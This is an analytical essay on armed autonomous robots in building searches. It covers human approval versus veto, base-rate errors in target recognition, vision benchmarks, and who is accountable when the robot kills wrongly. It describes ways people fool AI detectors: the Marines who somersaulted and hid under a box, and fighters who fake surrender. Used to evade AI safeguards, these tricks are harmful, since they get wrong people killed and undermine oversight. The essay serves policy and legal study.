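A commander can approve attacks in advance within a set area and time. Advance approval deals with slow operators and jamming, and it works reasonably well where everyone present is a lawful target, such as a trench in an area that civilians left months ago. In an occupied building, the robot would still have to choose whom to attack, which is the hard part. A narrower approval is more promising. An operator watching the hostage-taker could approve shooting him if he raises his gun, and the robot could then react in a fraction of a second. A person would still pick the target, although the robot would have to recognise the gesture.

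For shooting people, requiring human approval is a safer default than allowing a human veto. If the robot can wait ten seconds for an objection, it can wait ten seconds for approval. The two arrangements differ only when the operator says nothing, perhaps because they are unsure, distracted or cut off, in which case only the robot subject to a veto shoots. Patriot operators can even abort an interceptor in flight, which nobody can do with a bullet, and a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18. A veto makes sense against a mass of incoming missiles, which Hawley agrees would overwhelm operators who insisted on checking everything.

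If only the robot is in danger, little is lost by having it hold fire when the link fails. Soldiers following it through the door would have to keep their own weapons ready. Holding fire would be a bad rule if the robot were their only protection, which is a reason not to use one that way.

The robot can also protect soldiers without shooting. An expendable machine that weighs as much as a large man can stand in the doorway and block the bullets, push a soldier out of the way, or distract a gunman with a light and a siren. If it has misread the situation, it will probably bruise or frighten someone instead of killing them. This won't always work, and the Phantoms that reporters have seen are probably too slow and clumsy to try. But a robot that can't reach a doorway in time would probably also be too slow or clumsy to aim a rifle well.

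Pathak's argument still holds when someone will die within a few seconds, no operator foresaw the threat, and blocking or distracting the attacker wouldn't work. Such cases surely occur in house-to-house fighting. Requiring approval in those cases would get people killed if the robot would have shot the right person.

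## Can a robot tell whom it may lawfully kill?

An armed robot that fires within seconds saves lives only if it shoots the right person. Under the law of war, it can't identify that person just by looking for a gun. An enemy soldier asleep with his rifle in the next room is a lawful target, but a resident who has picked up a rifle to keep looters away from his children probably isn't.

### What the rules require in the back room

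Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026). So the robot has to identify what a person is doing as well as what he is holding. Fighters are also protected from attack if they clearly show that they want to surrender, or if wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape.

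For the person in the back room, the three rules raise these questions:

| Question | Rule | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a rifle or a tool? | Distinction | Recognition |
| Is this a fighter or a frightened resident? | Distinction | Recognition, plus a guess about intentions |
| Is the person surrendering? | Distinction | Recognition, plus a judgment about whether the gesture is clear enough |
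| Has a wound ended the person's part in the fight? | Distinction | Recognition, of the sort a medic does |
| How many people are behind the partition, and could a bullet reach them? | Proportionality | Recognition and prediction |
| Is killing this fighter worth the danger to them? | Proportionality | Value judgment |
| Should the robot shout a warning or look again first? | Precautions | Prediction, plus a value judgment about how much risk to accept |

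A recognition question has a right answer, so engineers can collect examples, train software on them and count its mistakes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is fairly optimistic about recognition. It shows ordinary software finding the red crosses on a military hospital's tents and trucks, and it rates recognizing protected symbols, surrender and possibly the wounded as "easy to difficult, but not impossible".

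The red cross is relatively easy for a robot to recognise, because its designers wanted it to be identifiable from far away. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people wear no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to work out from their condition whether they are surrendering, wounded or unarmed. It would also have to tell a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, when both may be motionless on the floor with a rifle beside them.

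A correct identification can also be lucky. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a soldier decides that somebody is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The soldier happens to be right, but the charity helps fighters too. A robot could similarly learn that men with rucksacks are fighters, and be right in every building where its developers tested it. Another of the paper's examples is a drone that normally checks its identification with an operator and against other intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its own camera, it may have to withdraw.

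Engineers can't collect the right answers to questions of value, such as whether shooting one gunman justifies a 10% chance of killing a child next door, because experienced commanders would disagree. The rule of proportionality doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies.

Commanders could make the value judgment in advance by ordering the robot never to fire if it detects anyone behind the target. The robot would then only have to recognise whether somebody is there. I think this is the best option for a robot that searches buildings, but it is crude. The robot would hold fire while a gunman killed a dozen hostages if a thirteenth person was standing behind him. Exceptions for cases like this would require the robot to recognise more things, such as how many people the gunman is about to kill.

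Only the rule of precautions favours robots. It requires armies to take all feasible precautions, and shouting a warning is more feasible for an expendable robot than for a soldier in a doorway. The law therefore arguably requires an army to be more patient when it sends a robot than when it sends a soldier.

### Five fighters and 45 civilians

Even very good recognition can produce a bad result when most of the people in a building are civilians. Suppose there are 5 fighters and 45 civilians, and the robot's software is right 95% of the time about each group. On average it flags 4.75 of the fighters, which is 95% of 5, and 2.25 of the civilians, which is 5% of 45. The civilians' share of the people it flags is then:

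2.25 ÷ (4.75 + 2.25) ≈ 32%

The robot is wrong about only one person in twenty, but if it shoots everyone it flags, about a third of the people it shoots will be civilians, because there are many more civilians than combatants.

To bring civilians below 5% of the people it flags while still finding 4.75 fighters, the robot would have to flag fewer than 0.25 civilians per building on average. That is about 0.6% of the 45 civilians, so it would need to make only a ninth as many mistakes about them. Even at that rate, if the mistakes are independent, it would flag at least one civilian in more than one search in five.

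The result depends heavily on who is in the building. Here is the same 95% recogniser among different groups of 50 people:

| Fighters | Civilians | Civilians' share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 25 | 5% |
| 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 1 | 49 | 72% |

For this reason, the good record of existing autonomous weapons is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in an apartment block. Armies already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Those uses fall near the top of the table. Foundation's plan to start on front lines away from civilians would keep the Phantom near the top too, but Pathak's building searches could fall anywhere in the table.

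Computer-security experts have faced the same base-rate problem for decades, because attacks are rare in ordinary network traffic. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that people in the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

The calculation assumes that the robot sees all 50 people, judges each once and is equally accurate whatever they are doing. The 95% figure is invented, because no one seems to have published a measurement of how well any machine tells fighters from civilians indoors.

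The assumption most unfair to the robot is that it judges each person only once. Suppose it looks twice and fires only if it flags the person both times. If the two errors were independent, it would wrongly flag only 0.25% of civilians, and civilians' share of those flagged would fall from 32% to 2.4%. But a broom that looks like a rifle from the doorway will probably still look like one a second later. In August 2021, American personnel watched a man in Kabul for about eight hours and apparently mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A second look helps only if it provides new information, such as a view from the other side of the room or the person's reaction to a shout.

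### Opponents who adapt

Civilians make up a larger share of the people shot when fighters learn how the software identifies them. If the fighters hide their rifles and dress like residents, so that the robot finds only half of them, it flags 2.5 fighters and still flags 2.25 civilians. Nearly half the people it shoots are then civilians, even though it mistakes no more civilians for fighters than before. The army could make the software less strict to catch the hidden fighters, but the software would then flag more residents too.

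Griffin's remark about soldiers fooling AI systems, reported by Hiru News, matches a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, they had to touch it without being detected.

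All eight succeeded, because the system had learned little beyond what a walking person looks like. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind the branches of a fir tree.

Scharre warned that the test didn't show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. A current model would very likely recognise a somersaulting Marine. The test also measured whether the system missed people, which is a different mistake from shooting a civilian. It is still relevant because the developers had finished training before the Marines chose their tricks, and the Marines needed only a day to find some that worked. An enemy who captures or watches a few Phantoms will have the same advantage until Foundation updates the software.

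Some tricks would also make the robot kill the wrong people. If fighters learned that it held fire when someone raised their hands, a few would pretend to surrender. That is illegal, but it happens, and the army would then be tempted to make the robot less likely to hold fire, even when people were really surrendering.

### How well machines see

The best general AI models now prove famous theorems but still misread pictures that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and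 letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

An armed robot would need the second kind of score, because it has to be right about every civilian it meets, on every search.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. It includes only questions that three people had independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them even with three attempts at each, and 27.5% of those that involved counting. Counting matters for proportionality, which requires knowing, for example, how many people are in the next room.

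These figures make the models look worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that at least one model got wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for the models. So 65.6% doesn't belong in the calculation above. The two tests show that strange visual failures still happen, but not how often they would occur in a robot.

Tests of military recognition are closer to the problem, though most of them involve vehicles, which are easier to recognise than people's intentions. The software does well on clear photographs and much worse in realistic conditions:

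- **Camouflage.** Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software to find and identify military vehicles. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100 when crews had covered the vehicles with branches, nets or other camouflage. Adding artificial camouflage to the training pictures brought the score back up to 69.9.
- **Real war footage.** Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a general model to sort vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in one, 88% in another and 45% in the third. They blamed the differences on video quality.
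- **Unfamiliar footage.** Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tried publicly available detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The best scored nearly 30 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed outlines. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

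The detectors in that last study only had to find "persons" and "vehicles". The study put tanks and family cars in the same category, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

The most useful result for anyone testing an armed robot comes from *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on photographs of vehicles with artificial snow added. One training method raised a model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy across all levels of snow, calculated from the paper's figures, rose only from about 30% to 32%. A larger model without that training scored 88.5% on clear pictures and about 63% across the snow. Testers who used only clear pictures would have thought the two models equally good, although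 one was about twice as accurate in snow. Smoke in a corridor could expose a similar difference.

The software that moves robots has a similar weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a simulated test in which a robot arm does familiar jobs with the camera moved, the lighting changed or distracting objects added. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six control models through it in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, and success rates fell from 96.5–98.1% on the ordinary tasks to about 71–85%. One model succeeded 40% of the time when the camera had moved, while changes in lighting did little harm to any of the models with published results. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar drop in another model, from 96.75% to 80.03%.

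Engineers are already fixing some of this. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports a control method whose performance fell by less than one percentage point when the cameras moved, compared with 16 points for an established model. Results on real robots are more mixed. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), better training raised a robot's success at a fiddly task with a headphone stand from 5 to 14 out of 30 when the camera was in a new position. The robot succeeded 30 times out of 30 with a laptop lid.

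The control studies are only indirect evidence because they involve handling headphones, not identifying fighters. They matter mainly because a walking robot's camera is always moving.

*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) addresses the problem closest to telling a rifle from a phone. Its software misclassified a student's book as a gun until it also analyzed the student's posture. Adding posture also let it detect a real gun that it had missed in a poor-quality picture. This is encouraging because a soldier would also look at posture. It would help less with a resident who is holding a broom like a rifle because he is terrified.

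### What soldiers get wrong

None of this shows that soldiers would do better. People also shoot the wrong person, and sometimes they do it on purpose.

In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza killed three Israeli hostages who had taken off their shirts and were carrying a white cloth on a stick. A robot that recognised the cloth, and had no reason to fear a trap, might have spared them. A robot would also not have been angry about the roadside bomb that killed a US Marine in Haditha in November 2005, after which members of his squad killed 24 Iraqi civilians, most of them inside houses.

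In 2020 an Australian military inquiry reported credible information about 39 unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan, none of them in the heat of battle. Better target recognition would not have prevented those killings, because the soldiers knew what they were doing. A robot wouldn't commit such murders on its own initiative, but it might well carry them out for a commander who misdescribed the targets, and it would not report him afterwards.

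These cases show that the human standard is far from perfect, as Arkin argued, but they don't provide an error rate. Investigators record only the killings that go wrong and come to light. Nobody counts how often a soldier opened a door, saw a man with a phone and held fire, so no one can say whether soldiers are right about 95% of civilians or 99.9%.

As Arkin pointed out, a robot can wait and accept damage, so it can be set to require stronger evidence than a soldier does before it shoots. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 70% of the fighters but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the civilians. In the building with 5 fighters and 45 civilians, it would flag 3.5 fighters and 0.045 civilians on average, so civilians would make up about 1.3% of the people flagged. These rates are invented too, but nearly all recognition software can be set to make fewer mistakes of one kind at the expense of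 more of the other.

At the stricter setting, the robot overlooks 1.5 fighters instead of 0.25, which matters most when other people are in danger. The stricter setting therefore suits a slow search, while Pathak's emergency creates pressure to use the looser one.

### A fair comparison

The fairest test would be to send soldiers and robots through the same buildings. Actors would play fighters, residents, wounded people and people trying to surrender, in proportions that resemble real searches, and the weapons would fire harmless ammunition. The test would need at least three kinds of team: soldiers alone, robots that decide for themselves, and robots that need an operator's approval. Without the third team, it would be unclear whether robots that outperformed soldiers did so because they decided for themselves or because they had cameras and no fear, advantages an army can get while still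 requiring human approval.

The testers would count the civilians and surrendering fighters each team shot, the fighters it missed and the casualties it took. They would also need to let the people playing the enemy study each robot and change their tactics, as the Marines did.

To be 95% confident that a robot wrongly flags fewer than 0.6% of civilians, testers would need it to meet about 540 of them without a mistake, the equivalent of only 12 searches of a building with 45 residents. This calculation assumes that each meeting is independent and resembles the real thing, which is optimistic, so a careful army would want several times as many. It would also have to repeat much of the test after any large change to the software.

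The comparison would still be imperfect. Soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them, so they would probably make fewer mistakes out of fear than in combat. An exercise also can't show how often soldiers commit murder. Both problems make the soldiers look better than they would in combat, and the testers should say so. But the test could also make the robots look better, because actors who know its rules may surrender much more clearly than a terrified man in a dark room.

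No army or company appears to have published a comparison like this. The West Point experiment came closest, but it tested how cadets used an AI's advice about aircraft and didn't compare them with a machine deciding alone. An army may have run a better test in secret. To show that a Phantom can be trusted to shoot without human approval, Foundation could start by testing the robot unarmed in a borrowed building, with 45 volunteers holding phones, brooms and scissors.

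## Who answers when the robot kills wrongly?

Even a robot that passed a test like that would sometimes shoot the wrong person. Investigators can ask a soldier who does this what he saw and why he fired. If a robot does it, they can question the people who built it, approved it and sent it in, but none of them chose that particular shot.

### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this objection. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) starts from the premise that fighting justly requires somebody to be morally and legally responsible for each death. Sparrow argues that an army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin, and that a dead man's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why he died. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to any weapon that *typically* leaves nobody to hold responsible.

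Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft correctly identifies the surrender and attacks deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow then asks who should be put on trial.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

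The commander is a better candidate, because an artillery officer already answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed in 2007, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a decision he didn't control.

That leaves the machine, which Sparrow argues nobody can punish because it can't suffer in a way anyone would take seriously. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the countries in the UN weapons talks have also affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

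Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to take the blame. An army could blame the commander anyway, but that would be unfair to him. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical because it wrongs either the people they kill or the commander who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the step about the commander. He accepts that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse a commander, because shells are unpredictable too. His argument therefore requires a machine whose choices are in some real sense its own, and he admits that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". A Phantom that shot a surrendering man would probably have misread his hands, an error much more like a stray shell than a decision to take no prisoners.

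*The Start Button Problem* (2025) disputes the same step. It argues that it is fair to blame the commander because he chose whether to switch the weapon on and could foresee that a machine acting by itself might make errors. This is convincing about blame for sending the robot, but less so about blame for the death, because an officer who accepted a tiny risk for a good reason doesn't deserve the same blame as one who shot a prisoner.

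### Horowitz's reply

Horowitz thinks somebody is always responsible. "The last point of human responsibility changes, but human responsibility never goes away," he told Duncan, adding, "at least according to Pentagon policy."

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a missile that uses its own software to find a target where communications are down. Nobody can call it back, but a commander has already authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to launch it, so people are accountable for whatever it hits. In another example, uncrewed aircraft hunt enemy bombers, and the commander who authorised the mission is accountable for the missiles the aircraft fire.

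The last point of human responsibility for a Phantom would be the order to enter the building. The commander would have to explain why he thought the robot was fit for the job, what he knew about the people inside, and why he gave it 20 minutes instead of five. He couldn't blame the software if he had sent the robot into a crowded school.

But if the tests had gone well and the order was sensible, the commander can justify giving it, even though the man was killed. Horowitz shows that somebody always has a duty to decide carefully. Sparrow wants somebody to be responsible when a careful decision ends in an unjust killing, and Horowitz's account doesn't identify such a person.

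Horowitz also concedes that such a weapon would be harder to prove effective against individual people than against ships or planes, and an armed Phantom would be aimed at people.

His guarantee also depends on the Pentagon enforcing its own rules. In a March interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider asked what good those rules were if the department's leaders ignored them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. That is logically fair, but less reassuring to the people the robot might shoot, who don't get to make that choice.

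At the UN, American officials have a longer list of responsible people, which includes commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March the American delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An officer who had checked the test results and honestly believed the robot would recognise a surrender could probably meet that standard, even if he was wrong.

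### A man puts down his rifle

Suppose a commander sends a Phantom into a building with orders to shoot anyone carrying a rifle, and the walls block the robot's radio signal. In a back room, a fighter lays his rifle on the floor and raises his hands. The software classifies the movement as reaching for the weapon, and the robot kills him.

Knowingly killing a man who has surrendered is a war crime. How courts would treat the robot's shot is partly guesswork, because no prosecutor had brought a war-crimes case over an AI weapon by May 2025, according to *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025).

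The operator had no signal, so he couldn't have stopped the shot. If the link had worked, a prosecutor would need to show that he saw the raised hands, had time to intervene and had a duty to do so. Clear video would be strong evidence if it lasted ten seconds but almost none if it lasted half a second.

Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on failures to supervise, because automation leaves people the job of supervising. But she warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, blame still centered on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over more and more of the flying.

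**The commander** did make a decision, but a prosecutor must also prove what was in his mind. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a death if he means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it *might* occur isn't enough. The result therefore depends heavily on what the commander knew:

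| What the commander knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The robot had passed its tests, and nobody had reported a problem | No crime |
| It failed to recognise about one surrender in 50 | Probably no intent, but possibly recklessness |
| It had shot two surrendering men last week, and nobody had fixed the fault | Strong evidence of recklessness |
| It couldn't recognise surrender at all, and the fighters inside were about to give up | Probably intent |

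If a robot wrongly kills one in every 50 people who surrender to it, an officer who sends in one robot can still expect any particular surrender to go well. A general who expects 100 surrenders during a campaign should expect about two wrongful killings, with an 87% chance of at least one. In theory, then, intent may be easier to prove against the general. But a court might reply that generals have always known that some of their soldiers would shoot prisoners, and that this alone doesn't make them murderers.

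Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and it would be much easier to prove than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but a 2008 International Criminal Court decision that Bo cites required direct intent. She expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk. The United States hasn't joined the court, so an American officer would more likely face a court-martial, which can also convict people of lesser offences such as dereliction of duty.

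Prosecutors can also use command responsibility, a doctrine that Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under the *Rome Statute*, commanders can be guilty of crimes by their forces if they "should have known" about them and failed to exercise proper control. This standard seems well suited to prosecuting an officer who never read the test report.

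Command responsibility probably doesn't apply, for reasons Spadaro (2023) sets out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The doctrine holds a superior responsible for a subordinate's crime, so it requires a human subordinate who committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A Phantom is a weapon and can't form an intention, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander also can't discipline it or train it the way he trains soldiers, who bring common sense and a basic morality.

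The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes using command responsibility against commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable, serious defects. But it also concedes that the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies and fails when applied to these weapons. Spadaro's reading fits the treaty better, and a new offence of recklessly deploying a defective weapon would be clearer than extending command responsibility.

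So if everybody behaved reasonably, nobody has committed a crime. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, says this isn't new. A soldier who honestly misread the gesture wouldn't be a criminal either, and Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if robots make it larger. Recent history supports him. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, and American investigators found no negligence when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado. Bo answers that armies shouldn't treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that AI adds more people who can each blame somebody else.

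Heller's argument does not remove one difference between soldiers and robots. Some soldiers shoot surrendering men on purpose, and courts can convict them. If robots did the searching, most wrongful killings would look like technical faults, and fewer people would go to prison. That would be better overall if far fewer people died, but worse if commanders grew careless because courts never punished anyone.

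### Suing the company

The man's family could try to sue Foundation in an American court, where they would have to prove that a software defect caused his death. Foundation would probably invoke the government-contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The Court protected manufacturers of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

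In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided in April, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to everything contractors do in a war zone. A suicide bomber who worked for a subcontractor had injured an American soldier at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, and the soldier sued the main contractor, Fluor, for failing to supervise the bomber. The justices let the claim go ahead by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the lax supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the decision also displaced the broader protection that other appeals courts had given contractors.

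Foundation's liability for a Phantom would depend heavily on the contract. If the Pentagon had set exactly how certain the robot must be before it fires, after Foundation disclosed the one-in-50 failure rate, the company would have a good defence. If the contract required only that the robot obey the law of war, the specifications would not address the defect, and the family could probably proceed with its suit. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling power but not how to build it. Foundation would generally get no protection either if the army bought a standard model unchanged.

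Horowitz's account helps Foundation. If the commander's order is the decision that counts, the company can argue that the shot was the military's own act. The US government is immune from lawsuits over combat activities in wartime, so the clearer the military's responsibility is, the less likely the family is to get money from anyone.

Neither Supreme Court case involved the family of an enemy fighter, and a court might dismiss such a family's claim for other reasons. The three dissenting justices in *Hencely* thought state law must not intrude on combat operations at all. A company that has missed payroll might also be unable to pay damages.

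### The state still answers

International law holds a country responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and generally doesn't require a guilty mind. Under the First Additional Protocol, nobody may attack a person they recognise, or *should* recognise, as having surrendered. If a competent soldier would have understood that raised hands meant surrender, a government could hardly defend the killing by arguing that its robot failed to recognise the gesture.

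The Lieber Institute article on accountability argues that a machine's unpredictable acts are hard to attribute to a state when no human specifically directed them. That seems too pessimistic in this case. The army armed the robot and ordered it into the building, so the shot is no harder to attribute than a missile that goes off course.

Enforcing the claim is much harder. The dead man's government could demand compensation, but no international court could hear the case without American consent. If the relatives themselves sued the United States, they would face state immunity, and much of the evidence about the software would probably be classified. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a government can settle its responsibility towards another state without showing the records to its own legislature or public.

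### What the proposed repairs would fix

Logs would show what the robot's camera saw, whether the operator had a signal, and whether anyone had reported the fault before. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require such records. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that an audit trail strengthens accountability by providing evidence against a commander.

But logs can't prove intent if nobody had it. They may also show that the software rated the man as a threat but not why. The army would hold the recordings, so they would help outsiders only if an independent body could see them. Many democracies already have such bodies for their intelligence agencies.

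**A named commander** would stop officers from blaming each other. The draft bill keeps responsibility with commanders, but somebody would still have to decide which one. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the person has agreed to be held responsible. But the agreement means little if the person signing is a junior officer who can't refuse.

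The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to decide and must answer for AI target recommendations that he "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". GIGA, a German research institute, points out that responsibility is spread across too many people to rest with a single commander. Whoever signs off should therefore be senior enough to have demanded better tests.

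A general's signature accepting responsibility for a robot can't establish the intent a criminal court needs to convict him, but the army could still remove him from his post if the robot kills wrongly. Navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep at the time.

**Legal review before use** is the only one of these repairs that might save the man's life. Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol must review every new weapon, and Pentagon policy also requires reviews. Reviewers could ask how often the robot misses a surrender, then reject it or restrict it to places where nobody is likely to surrender. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta, whom Bo quotes, has suggested that reviewers might be criminally responsible for a serious failure. But the reviewers work for the army that wants the weapon, and their work is usually secret.

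Lawyers who review a weapon approve it for a particular use. In July the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which automatically aims firearms at drones, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Legal approval for that use would not cover aiming the same guns at people.

Software updates make review even harder. The Pentagon's directive requires new tests after software changes, and new approval after large ones. If Foundation sent out an update every two weeks, repeating the test with 540 civilians each time would take about 14,000 encounters a year. Testers would be tempted to call most updates minor, even though a few dozen minor updates can add up to a major change in the weapon.

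A robot that kept learning in the field would be worse, because each Phantom would gradually become a weapon that nobody had reviewed. After a month among fighters who faked surrender, one might learn to ignore raised hands. Filler argues that a commander can't lawfully use a system whose behaviour he can't reliably understand in the situation at hand. That standard would probably rule this robot out.

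The simplest solution is to switch off learning during missions, collect the data and test one new version for the whole fleet. The army would lose some adaptability. Whenever an enemy found a trick that worked, the army would still have to choose between robots with a known fault and an untested fix.

Under **strict liability**, somebody pays for a wrongful death even if nobody proves fault. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed "war torts", which would make the state pay. The state is a better choice than the company because it decides where to use the robot and is less likely to go bankrupt. The family would no longer need to prove what the commander was thinking or how the software worked, and the army would have a financial reason to buy robots that recognise surrender.

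Strict liability wouldn't punish anyone, and a rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. In the United States, Congress would have to give up some of the government's immunity from lawsuits. Governments may also be reluctant to compensate the families of enemy fighters, even those killed unlawfully. The family would still have to prove that the fighter was surrendering, and the only evidence may be the robot's video.

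## Would robot armies deter war or make it easier to start?

Pathak promises that a big enough robot army would stop many wars from starting, which could save more lives than any rule about who approves a shot. His critics predict that leaders will fight more often if they risk machines instead of soldiers. If the critics are right, even very accurate robots could increase deaths.

### What Russia and China accept

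Pathak's claim that rivals won't hold back is mostly right about Russia. In 2024 Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. At November's Review Conference Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so governments spent the whole week in informal talks. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency whom Deen quotes, says Russia also insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the final text.

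Russia has been arming robots for years, with mixed results. In 2017 its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, published a video of a humanoid called FEDOR firing a pistol with each hand, and said that Russia was not building a Terminator. FEDOR later went to the International Space Station, and no public record shows it in combat. Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a cannon, in Syria in 2018, but its operators repeatedly lost contact with it. Russia's V2U drone supports Pathak's case better, if Ukrainian intelligence is right that it picks its own targets.

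In 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They defined such weapons so narrowly that hardly any army would want one. Among other things, a weapon had to work without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to switch off once started, kill indiscriminately and keep learning by itself. A Phantom with a working off switch would fall outside that definition even if it chose every target.

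The Chinese army has shown robot dogs with rifles, and it displayed four-legged "robot wolves" at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Neither display made clear whether a person or the robot chooses the targets.

Russia and China are arming robots, and American restraint would not stop them. The evidence that either country lets ground robots choose whom to shoot is much weaker.

Pathak could make a better argument by pointing out that cheating would be hard to detect. If China promised that a person would approve each robot's decision to fire, the United States would struggle to check, because removing that step may take only a change to a software setting. Cheating would still matter only if it helped win battles, as it might when heavy jamming cuts robots off from their operators.

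### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

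No written statement released after the talks records this agreement. But in November 2024, the White House said in its published account of a meeting between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Xi's government has used similar language before. Its account of the September summit called for keeping AI "always under human control", Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*, but that phrase isn't specific to weapons.

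The agreement Bessent described could also permit Pathak's robot. He began with "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human. A robot shooting a man in a back room during a search is not a major operation, and a human would have ordered the search anyway.

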